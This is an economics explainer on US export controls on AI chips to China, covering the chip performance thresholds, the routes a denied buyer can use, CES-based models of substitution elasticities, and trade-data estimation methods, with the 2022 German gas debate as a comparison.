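# Substitution elasticities between export-controlled AI chips and their alternatives: how to estimate them and what they decide

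## What is being substituted, and what an elasticity measures

Export controls on AI chips are laws that forbid sellers to supply certain buyers with advanced computing chips unless a government grants a licence. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022 to limit the computing power, or compute, that Chinese AI developers can use. A developer who cannot buy the chip it wants may instead get compute from weaker chips, Chinese chips, data centers in other countries or smuggled chips. Economists measure how readily a buyer makes such a switch with the elasticity of substitution. When it is high, a control mostly redirects demand toward other sources of compute, rather than leaving the buyer with less compute and so less AI capability. No accepted estimate exists for AI chips, and much of the dispute over whether the controls work is implicitly about this number.

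### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip that specializes in the arithmetic of AI. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first designed to draw images for games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs suit AI because the core of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU performs many of those multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor performs few. Nvidia, an American company, designs the GPUs that AI developers use most but does not manufacture them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of the world's AI chips, which narrows the choice for buyers seeking a supplier outside the US government's control.

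Developers use this compute for research, for training and for inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers over vast quantities of data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Demand for both has grown fast, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites a breakdown that attributes about 40 percent of such growth to using more chips, 27 percent to better chips and 33 percent to longer training runs. Those shares come from developers who could mostly buy the chips they wanted, so they do not measure what a restricted developer could achieve. They do show that better chips are only one way to increase training compute. A buyer without the best chips can still use more chips or train for longer, within the limits of its money,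 electricity and time.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for inference is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

### What the United States has denied to China

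The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip rules, and it needs a yardstick for deciding which chips they cover. Its main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of two counts the two operations in a multiply-accumulate, a multiplication followed by an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so multiplying by bit length puts speeds at different precisions on one scale. Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second or half as many 16-bit ones.

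The October 2022 rules required a licence for any chip that both had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. This stopped sales to China of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Because the rules covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could slow the data links, leave the rest of each chip almost unchanged, and sell the modified chips there as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS tightened the rules and ended those sales too. In 2024 it added limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator.

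By January 2025 the strictest category covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by chip area, and the test catches small but powerful chips that a buyer might otherwise combine in bulk. The AI Diffusion Rule of that month also put quotas on customers in much of the world. Each customer was allowed 26.9 million TPP per year, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs, according to National Law Review (2026), a legal news publication. BIS abandoned the rule that spring, before most of its requirements applied, and a law firm briefing, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), records its formal rescission in November 2026.

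Under the 2025 criteria, the best chip Nvidia could offer China was the H20, which it designed mainly for export. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip on sale in the United States then had 23.6 times the TPP of the best exportable one. The gap shrank to 3.54 times after President Trump agreed in December 2025 to sales of the more powerful H200. BIS put this change into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. But on November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Two days later, a BIS rule on renting chips in foreign data centers took effect.

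### The routes open to a denied buyer

Before November 2026, National Law Review counts three ways for a Chinese company to obtain the computing power of chips it could not lawfully buy: rent time on them abroad, have someone divert them through a third country, or design its own chip and hire a foreign factory to make it. With the lawful and domestic alternatives added, the list comes to six:

- Weaker or older chips, which fall below the legal thresholds.
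- More units, so that a larger number of permitted chips does the work of a few better ones, with higher bills for electricity and for the network that joins them.
- Chinese makers, above all Huawei, whose accelerators carry the name Ascend.
- Makers in third countries. This includes foreign foundries, the contract factories that could produce a Chinese design.
- Rented chips abroad. The developer sends its work over a network to a data center it does not own, and no chip enters China.
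- Gray-market imports: controlled chips that reach China outside authorized channels, smuggled ones among them.

How open these routes are depends on enforcement as well as price. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the controls rely on an ability to detect diversion, keep restricted parties off cloud services and stop them from pooling weaker chips, but provide none of these abilities.

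*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that China would have about 4.6 million accelerators by the end of 2025: some 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. It left out smuggled chips, which are hard to count, and chips rented abroad, which were outside its scope. The figures are old projections, and the total counts chips of very different power equally. An H800 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, or nearly seven H20s by Del Sozzo and colleagues' ratios.

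### A common unit and its blind spot

Analysts usually deal with this by converting every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Other analysts convert by TPP, and for most chips the two methods agree, because halving the bit length usually doubles the rate of operations. An H100e figure still needs to be accompanied by its conversion method. Uncertainty in the chip counts also carries over to H100e figures, and Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals mostly span a factor of about two.

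The greater weakness is that H100e measures only arithmetic. Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. A chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory or waiting for other chips, and H100e doesn't account for either. For example, the H100 and the H200 contain the same processor and have the same TPP, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory to the H100's five, and its stacks are of a newer type. The think tank IFP points out that this makes the H200 better for inference.

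Epoch AI has since built the Inference Performance Index, which includes memory and the links between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request draws on a long stored context. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that on this index one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has eight times the capacity of an H200. In TPP the lead is about 3.5 times. In a check with the model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput. The choice of unit still makes a large difference to measured growth. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in 8-bit arithmetic and 4.6-fold in inference capacity.

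The choice of unit affects elasticity estimates because both the quantity and the price of compute depend on it. Suppose two chips each count as one H100e, but the second has slow memory and serves half as many users. If the second chip costs 60 percent as much as the first, it is 40 percent cheaper per H100e but 20 percent more expensive per user served. An analyst working in H100e would see buyers reject the apparently cheaper chip and wrongly conclude that they are unwilling to switch. The analyst needs to measure effective compute, which is the useful work that remains after differences in chip quality, networking losses and downtime.

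### Three elasticities

An elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity when a price changes by one percent. Three elasticities matter for chip controls.

The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of two goods used when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose a developer gets 100 units of compute from American chips and 100 from Chinese chips, at the same price per unit. An export control then makes the American units 10 percent more expensive, for example because smugglers charge a premium. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio of Chinese to American compute rises from 1 to 1.1², or 1.21. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises only to about 1.05. The elasticity doesn't determine the total amount of compute, since the ratio is 1.21 whether the developer ends up with 121 Chinese units and 100 American ones or with 60.5 and 50.

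Chip specifications are a poor guide to the elasticity of substitution. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in 2025 the best GPU from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's best in 16-bit arithmetic, with similar memory. But they judged the margin too small to justify switching, partly because programmers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which remains ahead of its competitors. This suggests that the elasticity is lower than the specifications alone imply, although a shortage of AMD chips would have the same effect on sales.

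The demand elasticity is the percentage fall in total compute purchases when the price of compute, averaged over every source the buyer uses, rises by one percent. If that price rises by 10 percent and the demand elasticity is 0.5, the developer's purchases fall from 200 units to about 190, and it spends more money than before. At an elasticity of 2, they fall to about 165 and its spending drops. A laboratory with a rich parent company or state backing probably has an elasticity closer to 0.5. That would mean it spends more to keep most of its compute, but not that it can easily switch suppliers.

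The supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the amount a source delivers when the price it receives rises by one percent. Suppose Chinese factories deliver 100 units and the price rises by 10 percent. With a supply elasticity of 0.5 they would deliver about 5 more units, and with an elasticity of 3 about 33 more. The elasticity differs by source and depends on the time allowed. A factory already running at capacity can add almost nothing within a quarter, whatever the price, but perhaps a great deal within three years.

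Whether controls redirect demand or reduce capability depends on all three. Suppose a control removes all the American units from the developer with 100 American and 100 Chinese units. If the developer finds the two kinds almost interchangeable and Chinese factories can double their output at little extra cost, it soon has 200 units again, and the control has only changed where they come from. If the developer is just as willing to substitute but the factories cannot expand, it has only 100 units despite the high elasticity of substitution. If the factories double their output but the developer's software runs badly on the new chips, the number of chips recovers but the effective compute does not. Even when the elasticity of substitution is high, then, a control redirects demand only where supply of the alternative can also grow.

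Public debate tends to confuse these. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, urged Washington to permit sales, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. That is a claim about Chinese supply over several years, and it could be true even if Chinese developers still found Huawei's chips a poor replacement today. Commentators often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company reported to have relied on a few thousand H800s, as a sign that controls fail. Its engineers made up for the chips' slow data links with cleverer software. They substituted engineering effort for hardware, which is little evidence of how readily a developer would switch from one chip to another.

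Purchases can also change for reasons unrelated to price. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Anyone who mistook those missing imports for a preference for Chinese chips would overestimate the elasticity of substitution.

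## Setting up the model: a chip control as a higher price for compute

An export control is a prohibition, but it affects a developer much like a price rise, because the developer can still get compute at a higher cost per useful unit. Economists can therefore combine the three elasticities to estimate how much compute the developer ends up with. Two simple models cover most cases. Model A assumes that the alternative chips are worse than the denied ones but available in any quantity the developer will pay for. Model B assumes that the alternatives are just as good but scarce.

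### Turning a ban into a price

The method comes partly from the economics of rationing. In 1941 Erwin Rothbarth defined virtual prices as those at which consumers would freely choose the quantities that a ration allowed them. Diewert and Feenstra (2022) recount in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* that John Hicks had proposed much the same method a year earlier for products not yet on sale.

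Suppose a developer would buy 1,000 chips at a price of 100 each, but a control limits it to 200 chips. If the developer would also have bought only 200 at a price of 250, the virtual price is 250. The control then reduces its purchases as much as a 150 percent tariff would, and economists call that rate the control's tariff equivalent.

Under a total ban, the virtual price is the price at which the developer would buy no chips. Nobody observes that price, and in the most common model it is infinite. A more useful number is the price wedge, the gap between what a restricted buyer pays for a unit of effective compute from the sources it still has and what an unrestricted buyer pays. If compute costs P times what it did, a developer with demand elasticity ε buys P^(−ε) times as much as before.

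### Model A: worse chips in unlimited supply

Model A combines the two kinds of chip with a CES function, a formula that turns several inputs into one output with a constant elasticity of substitution between them:

C = [a·x^((σ−1)/σ) + b·y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here C is effective compute, x is the number of controlled chips, y is the number of other chips, a and b reflect how useful each kind is, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. A developer that spends its money as efficiently as it can pays this much for one unit of effective compute, where p is the price of a controlled chip and q the price of another chip:

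P = [a^σ·p^(1−σ) + b^σ·q^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

The two terms inside the bracket stand in the same proportion as the developer's spending on the two kinds. If controlled chips take a share s of the money, the second term makes up 1 − s of the bracket. A ban amounts to letting p rise without limit. When σ is greater than 1, the first term then shrinks to nothing and the bracket falls to 1 − s of its old size. Raising that fraction to the power outside the bracket gives the increase in unit cost:

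P after ÷ P before = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1))

The formula no longer contains the prices or the usefulness of each chip, so an analyst needs only s and σ. Diewert and Feenstra use it to value a new product, and a ban is the same event in reverse. *New Goods and Index Numbers* applied an early version to six US imports that new countries had begun to supply. Trade economists use a similar formula for whole countries. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare show in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* that in a broad family of trade models, a country's gain or loss depends only on the change in its share of spending on domestic goods and on one elasticity.

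For s, the usual starting point is the recollection of Jensen Huang that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, which he repeated in an interview quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). With s = 0.95, Model A gives:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Cost of a unit of compute | Compute bought if ε = 0.5 | Compute bought if ε = 1 |
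|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 times | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | 4.5 times | 47% | 22% |
| 5 | 2.1 times | 69% | 47% |
| 10 | 1.4 times | 85% | 72% |

At an ε of 1, the developer's total spending stays constant, so if compute costs 2.1 times as much, the developer can buy just under half as much. Raising σ from 3 to 10 changes the control from crippling to costly but manageable, and both values are within the range that economists commonly discuss for traded goods.

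When σ is 1 or less, no finite price compensates for the ban, because a developer without the controlled chip gets no compute, however many other chips it buys. At exactly 1, the CES function becomes x^s·y^(1−s), which is zero whenever x is zero. Below 1, compute is also zero without the controlled chip. That can't be literally true of AI chips in general. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, so developers can do at least some useful work without Nvidia.

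The 95 percent figure may be unreliable. It is a round number from an executive who was arguing for permission to sell, and the formula is sensitive to it. At σ = 3, a share of 93 percent multiplies the cost by 3.8, and a share of 97 percent multiplies it by 5.8. The figure also covers all of Nvidia's Chinese business, including the weaker chips that the 2022 rules still allowed it to sell, and leaves out compute that Chinese developers rented abroad. Both problems probably make 95 percent too high for the first controls.

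Later market shares are no better, because by then the controls and Beijing's own preference for Chinese chips had pushed them down. Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, reported Huang's claim that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero. The brokerage Bernstein, which ChinaTechNews cites, estimated about 40 percent for 2025 and predicted 8 percent for 2026. An analyst who put 8 percent into Model A at σ = 3 would find that a ban raises the cost of compute by only 4 percent. The right s is the share that controlled chips would have had if nobody had restricted them.

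### Model B: equally good chips in limited supply

Model B drops the difference in quality. Every chip does the same work, so there is one price for compute, and the difficulty is that the remaining sources cannot simply produce whatever the buyer wants. Let the developer buy one unit of compute in total at a price of 1 before the control. The denied source provides s of that and the other sources provide 1 − s. With supply elasticity η, the other sources deliver (1 − s)·P^η when the price is P, and the developer wants P^(−ε). The price settles where these two amounts are equal:

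P^(−ε) = (1 − s)·P^η, so P = (1 − s)^(−1/(η+ε))

Putting that price back into the demand formula gives the compute the developer keeps:

C after ÷ C before = (1 − s)^(ε/(η+ε))

Suppose s = 0.55, which was also the share of its gas that Germany bought from Russia before 2022, and ε = 1. If the other sources cannot expand at all (η = 0), the price rises to 2.2 times its old level and compute falls to 45 percent of its old level. At η = 1, the price rises to 1.5 times and compute falls to 67 percent. At η = 3, the price rises to 1.2 times and compute falls to 82 percent.

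The demand elasticity matters too. A developer with a lower ε bids the price up further, and the higher price draws out more supply. With η = 1, a developer with an ε of 0.5 pays 1.7 times the old price and keeps 77 percent of its compute, while one with an ε of 2 pays 1.3 times and keeps 59 percent. When η is zero, supply is fixed, so bidding more doesn't get the developer any more compute.

The right model depends on the route. Model A suits a developer buying permitted but weaker chips from a maker with spare capacity. Model B suits smuggled H100s, which are the same as the denied chips but arrive in limited numbers. It also suits Nvidia chips rented abroad when the market is tight. Huawei's chips need both models because they differ from Nvidia's and their supply is limited. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China told the Associated Press in June 2026 that Chinese demand for AI chips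 still exceeded supply, which suggests that Model A alone is not enough.

The two models can be hard to tell apart from total compute alone. With s = 0.55 and ε = 1, Model A leaves the developer with 67 percent of its compute at σ = 3 and 82 percent at σ = 5, and Model B gives the same figures at η = 1 and η = 3. The models differ in what happens to the alternative chips: in Model A their price stays the same but they do less, while in Model B their price rises. An analyst who sees compute fall while the price of Chinese chips holds steady should look first at quality, provided that sellers are free to raise their prices and are not rationing buyers instead.

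When both conditions hold and ε is 1, the shares the developer keeps multiply. With σ = 5 and η = 1, the developer keeps 82 percent of 67 percent, or about 55 percent. So neither model alone gives the whole effect of a control on a supplier like Huawei.

### Who collects the wedge

A ban raises the price of compute as a tariff does, but the difference between the old and new price goes to whoever can still supply compute instead of to a treasury. In Model B with s = 0.55, ε = 1 and η = 0, a developer that spent 100 before the control still spends 100 and gets 45 units. The sellers of those 45 units used to receive 45 for them, so they collect an extra 55 for the same output. At η = 1 they also collect an extra 55, but they deliver 67 units. Half of the extra money covers the cost of the added output, and the other half is profit.

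On the gray market, this money goes to smugglers, though part of it pays for their risk and for middlemen. When developers rent abroad, it goes to the owners of the data centers. When they buy Chinese chips, it goes to Huawei and its rivals, who can spend it on new capacity and so weaken the control later. Model A has no such windfall, because the developer's extra cost is wasted on more chips, electricity and engineering for the same result.

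A government can collect some of the wedge by allowing sales and charging for them. The White House announced a 25 percent surcharge on H200 sales to China. If the United States licensed unlimited sales of a perfect substitute with that surcharge, the price in Model B could not exceed 1.25 times its old level, since buyers would turn to the licensed chips. With η = 1, the developer would keep 80 percent of its compute instead of 67 percent, and the treasury would collect about 6 percent of the developer's spending. A cap on licensed sales would push the price above that ceiling again, and the licence holders or their Chinese customers would keep the difference.

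### Why the answer changes with time

Both σ and η grow as buyers and sellers have longer to adjust. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) measures this effect for ordinary trade using changes in most-favored-nation tariffs, the standard rates that a country charges partners without a special agreement. Such a change affects many partners whose own trade did not prompt it, so later changes in their exports are plausibly an effect of the tariff. A one percent tariff increase cut trade by 0.76 percent in the short run and by about 2 percent in the long run, and the adjustment took seven to ten years.

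Using those two figures as values of σ for chips would be a mistake, because they are averages over all kinds of goods, come from modest tariff changes, and mix the buyer's willingness to switch with the seller's ability to expand. Used that way, they would imply that a ban is impossible to compensate for at first and, if s is 0.95, raises costs 20-fold later. Boehm and colleagues attribute the slow response to the costs of adjusting exports, which rise disproportionately when exporters try to adjust quickly. The useful finding for chips is that the long-run response was more than two and a half times the short-run one.

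Adjustment takes time in this market because programmers have to rewrite software for an unfamiliar chip and manufacturers have to add factories. In Model B, the sequence of 45, 67 and 82 percent can roughly represent a single control at three moments, as η rises from 0 to 1 to 3. The US government has also kept revising the controls, so buyers have been responding to changing rules for about four years. If chips adjusted as slowly as the average good, almost everything observed so far would understate the long-run elasticities.

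Chips already in place delay the effect of a control. The models describe purchases, but a developer that bought heavily before a control can keep using those chips for years. Its total compute therefore falls by less at first than its purchases do, and the shortage becomes more serious later, when the old chips fall behind newer ones.

### The German gas debate

Economists have had a public argument in which an assumed elasticity determined the forecast. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated the effect on Germany of losing Russian gas. It assumed that new imports would replace only a small part of the gas and that power stations switching to coal would free up more, leaving a gas shortfall of 30 percent. Its simpler model was a CES function with two inputs, gas and everything else in the economy. Published studies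 suggested elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 for many uses, but the paper used 0.1 to be cautious. This gave a loss of a little over 2 percent of output. The paper's range across all its methods was 0.5 to 3 percent of GDP.

Trade unions and business associations paid for other studies, which forecast losses of 6 to 12 percent. Many critics expected the shortage to cascade, with less gas leading to less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that using such mathematical models was irresponsible.

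The whole dispute can be restated as one about σ. In *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), a 20 percent cut in gas reduces output by 20 percent when σ is zero, by 2.7 percent when it is 0.05 and by 0.2 percent when it is 1. *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo* (Geerolf, 2023) applies the same equation to the 30 percent shortfall and shows that lowering the elasticity from 0.1 to 0.04 raises the loss from 2.3 percent to 15.3 percent. Both elasticities were within the range of published estimates. Geerolf had presented a version of this critique in April 2022, before anyone knew the outcome.

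The losses are finite even though these elasticities are far below 1, because Germany was losing only part of its gas. In the same equation, a complete and permanent loss would have reduced output to zero.

Russia cut its gas deliveries from June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. German GDP grew by nearly 2 percent that year, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the fourth quarter and then stagnated. Gas consumption that winter was about 20 percent lower than in earlier years. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20 percent, but the rest of industry barely declined, so the feared cascade did not occur. At a 20 percent shortfall, the CES equation gives a loss of 0.7 percent with σ = 0.1 and 4.6 percent with σ = 0.04. The outcome fits the higher elasticity better, though nobody knows how the economy would have done with Russian gas, and two of the three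 people who wrote the retrospective had helped make the original forecast.

New supply made up for more of the lost gas than flexible demand did. The cutoff removed gas equal to 41 percent of earlier consumption, and extra imports from other countries replaced 33 percentage points of that, far more than the original forecast had allowed for. In Model B's terms, the forecasters were about right on demand and too pessimistic about η.

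This precedent lends some support to the view that controls fail, but gas differs from chips in important ways. Gas made up about 1 percent of German spending, and Moll and colleagues show that at σ = 0.05 a share of 2 percent would have raised the loss from 2.7 to 4.5 percent. Controlled chips made up most of Chinese developers' spending on accelerators. Many other countries also sell gas that is nearly identical to Russia's. When Moll and colleagues presented their paper, the economist Benjamin Harris asked why the semiconductor shortage of the preceding years had damaged production so much more than the loss of the gas.

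### When the elasticity is not constant

More fundamentally, Geerolf objects to using a single elasticity. German chemical companies could replace the gas they burned for heat but not the gas they used as a raw material. Evidence that firms had replaced the first few percent of their gas therefore didn't prove that they could replace the last few, and he argues that σ probably declines as an input becomes scarcer. Bachmann and colleagues had conceded that σ is hard to determine for large changes. In the model, the gas price would have to rise about 35-fold to cut use by 30 percent at σ = 0.1, and Geerolf found it implausible that an economy could face such a price and lose only 2.3 percent of its output.

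The objection is stronger against Model A, which estimates an elasticity from ordinary purchasing decisions and extrapolates it to a total ban. Suppose other chips can do four-fifths of a developer's work fairly well (σ = 10) and one-fifth badly (σ = 2), and controlled chips account for 95 percent of spending on each part. The ban makes the easy work 1.4 times as expensive and the hard work 20 times as expensive, so the original mix of work would cost 5.1 times as much. Using the average elasticity, 8.4, would give an increase to only 1.5 times the original cost. The developer would presumably keep its bill down by abandoning most of the hard work, and a figure for average cost would not include the loss of that work.

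Using an average σ when its value is uncertain causes a similar error. Geerolf notes that, in the gas model, the loss calculated at an average elasticity is smaller than the average of the losses calculated at each elasticity. For chips, if σ is equally likely to be 3 or 10, the expected cost is 2.9 times the old one, but a calculation at the midpoint of 6.5 puts it at only 1.7 times. Analysts should calculate the cost over the whole range of σ and then average the results.

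A constant elasticity may also exaggerate the loss. In a CES function, some demand remains at any price, and the formula counts the value of those last few purchases, whereas real buyers eventually stop buying. Diewert and Feenstra tested the difference on 19 varieties of frozen orange juice from a single grocery store near Chicago. The CES function valued new varieties about six times as highly as a more flexible function in which demand reaches zero at a finite price.

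The juice result doesn't justify dividing Model A's answer by a similar factor. Each new juice variety had a small share of sales, and Diewert and Feenstra's argument that CES gives the larger figure relies on a property of the demand curve that they establish only for products with up to half of total spending. For a product with 95 percent of spending and σ = 5, the straight-line approximation they use as a lower bound gives a cost increase of 190 percent, against 111 percent from the CES formula, so it is no longer a lower bound. The direction of the error is therefore unknown for a near-monopoly like Nvidia's, and Model A is better for comparing scenarios than for producing a headline number.

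### Substitutability as a source of power

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to model coercion. A dominant country, the hegemon, can threaten to withhold an input from foreign firms. Its power is the gap between how well those firms do with the input and how well they do without it. When production follows nested CES functions, that gap can be measured from spending shares and elasticities of substitution, which Model A also uses.

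They stress that a supplier's power grows disproportionately as it nears total control, so that controlling 95 percent of an input gives much more power than controlling 85 percent. In Model A with σ = 3, losing a supplier with 85 percent of spending raises costs to 2.6 times their original level, and losing one with 95 percent raises them to 4.5 times. A modest rival supplier therefore makes a buyer much more secure, which helps to explain why a government might subsidize chips that its own developers would rather not use.

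In their account, σ is partly the result of earlier choices. Their main example is international payments, where a system becomes more useful as more banks join it, and its success leaves the alternatives small and of poor quality. Nvidia's CUDA has a similar advantage, since programmers write for the platform that other programmers already use. A government that expects coercion will subsidize the home alternative and restrict the foreign one. In the simplest version of the model, every country does this until it has cut itself off completely, which leaves them all worse off. Beijing seems to be taking the first step. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese officials were encouraging companies to use domestic chips by the time Washington agreed to H200 sales.

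Clayton and colleagues also find that a hegemon can gain by promising to limit its coercion, because others then stay dependent on it. That is close to Huang's case for selling to China. But their hegemon wants concessions and profits from foreign firms that keep buying. Washington wants to limit Chinese compute, and China's dependence on American chips doesn't do that if Washington never withholds them.

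*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) traces power to the network of world trade, in a model where firms can substitute among the suppliers of each input. The trade balance between two countries explains almost none of the difference in power between them. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, use a simpler measure based on each country's dependence on imports from the other in each sector, with more weight on sectors where buyers find it hard to switch. On this measure, Taiwan is powerful because of semiconductors rather than its size. They also find that when relations between two countries worsen, the threatened country tends to cut its imports from the other, which would make any elasticity estimated from calmer years a poor guide. Their elasticities describe whole sectors, and an AI accelerator may be much harder to replace than the average product in its sector.

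## Estimating substitution from trade data, and switching to third-country suppliers

Most estimates of σ come from customs records, which show how buyers divide their imports among supplying countries. Economists look for times when one supplier became more expensive and measure how much buyers shifted to the others. This method works well for lathes or steel but badly for AI chips, because a ban leaves no price to measure and customs codes group accelerators with ordinary electronics. The same records are more useful for judging one way around a control, buying from a country that has not joined it.

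### Estimating σ from tariffs

Estimates from trade data usually start with an assumption that Paul Armington, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, proposed in 1969. He treated the same product from two countries as two different goods. A Japanese lathe and a German lathe are then imperfect substitutes, and the CES function from Model A can combine them.

An analyst who simply compared prices with sales would probably get σ wrong. A maker that improves its lathe can raise the price and still sell more, so the data would suggest that buyers hardly mind paying extra. Tariffs avoid much of this problem, because a government can change what the buyer pays without changing the machine. If China taxes Japanese lathes at rate t_J and German lathes at rate t_G, and neither maker adjusts its own price, then

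ln(V_J ÷ V_G) = constant − σ × ln[(1 + t_J) ÷ (1 + t_G)]

where V is the value of imports before the tariff. Suppose China puts a new 10 percent tariff on Japanese lathes only, and Japanese sales then fall by 38 percent relative to German ones. That matches a σ of 5, since 1.1^(−5) is 0.62.

Lionel Fontagné, Houssein Guimbard and Gianluca Orefice have used tariffs in this way to estimate elasticities product by product. The method is hard to apply to chips and servers because most large economies abolished their ordinary tariffs on both under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which China joined in 2003. An estimate for processors therefore has to rely on the few countries and years in which tariffs still changed.

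Analysts of chip controls tend to borrow an elasticity from other goods. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, use 5, which they describe as standard for differentiated manufactured goods, and also try 3 and 7. In the Model A example of a total ban, with a 95 percent share for controlled chips, compute costs 4.5 times as much with an elasticity of 3 but only 1.6 times as much with 7. Bonnet and colleagues add that advanced chips with few substitutes may have an elasticity below 5, which would make the higher costs more likely.

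### Estimating the effect of a control

Economists can also study how trade changed when a control took effect, but it is hard to work out what would have happened without it. Demand for chips soared when people worked from home in 2020 and 2021, then dropped sharply in 2022, the year of the first AI chip controls. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore count part of an ordinary slump as an effect of the controls.

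A difference-in-differences design deals with this by comparing the trade that a control covers with similar trade that it doesn't. Bonnet and colleagues compare across both products and destinations. Suppose US exports of controlled chips to China fall to 50 percent of their old level, while exports of uncontrolled chips to China fall to 80 percent, apparently because Chinese demand was weakening. Suppose also that US exports to other countries fall to 90 percent of their old level for controlled chips and hold steady for uncontrolled ones, so demand was also shifting away from controlled chips outside China. Dividing 0.5 by 0.8 and then by 0.9 gives 0.69, so the control accounts for a fall of about 31 percent in exports of controlled chips to China.

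A gravity regression makes such comparisons for a great many trade flows at once. The original version predicted trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. Modern versions replace most of those measurements with fixed effects, which are separate constants for each group of observations. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, used monthly exports of 672 machinery and electronics products from 36 countries to 190 destinations between January 2018 and September 2023. He included four sets of constants:

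- One for each pair of countries and product, which absorbs lasting influences such as distance.
- One for each exporter, product and month, which absorbs changes in what a country can make.
- One for each importer, product and month, which absorbs changes in a country's demand for a product from all suppliers.
- One for each pair of countries and month, which absorbs exchange rates and most of the US–China tariff war.

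His estimate of the control's effect is the change in US sales of processors to China that remains after all this. From October 2022 the quantity fell by 56 percent. Because he compares the United States with other countries that sell processors to China, this is close to the change in the ratio of US sales to other suppliers' sales. To calculate σ, an analyst also needs the change in their relative price, which customs records do not contain. The recorded price of US processors fell by about 18 percent, a change within the margin of error. Dividing the change in quantity by this change in price would give an elasticity with the wrong sign, as if Chinese buyers bought fewer US processors because they had become cheaper.

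The relevant price is the virtual price. A fall of 56 percent is consistent with a 32 percent rise in that price if σ is 3, or a 9 percent rise if σ is 10. Customs records give no reason to prefer either value of σ. An outside measure of the wedge between the virtual and observed prices, such as a smuggler's premium, would help.

Bonnet and colleagues instead assume the elasticity and calculate the export tax that would have had the same effect as the control. They estimate that US chip exports to China fell by 21.6 percent, divide by an assumed elasticity of 5, and get a tax of 4.3 percent. This approximation works only for small changes. It would give a tax of 20 percent even for a complete halt in trade, whereas with a constant elasticity of 5 a fall of 99 percent corresponds to a tax of about 150 percent. The 4.3 percent is also an average over whole categories of chips, including many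 that the United States never restricted, so it is a poor guide to the wedge on an H100.

### The 2007 China rule

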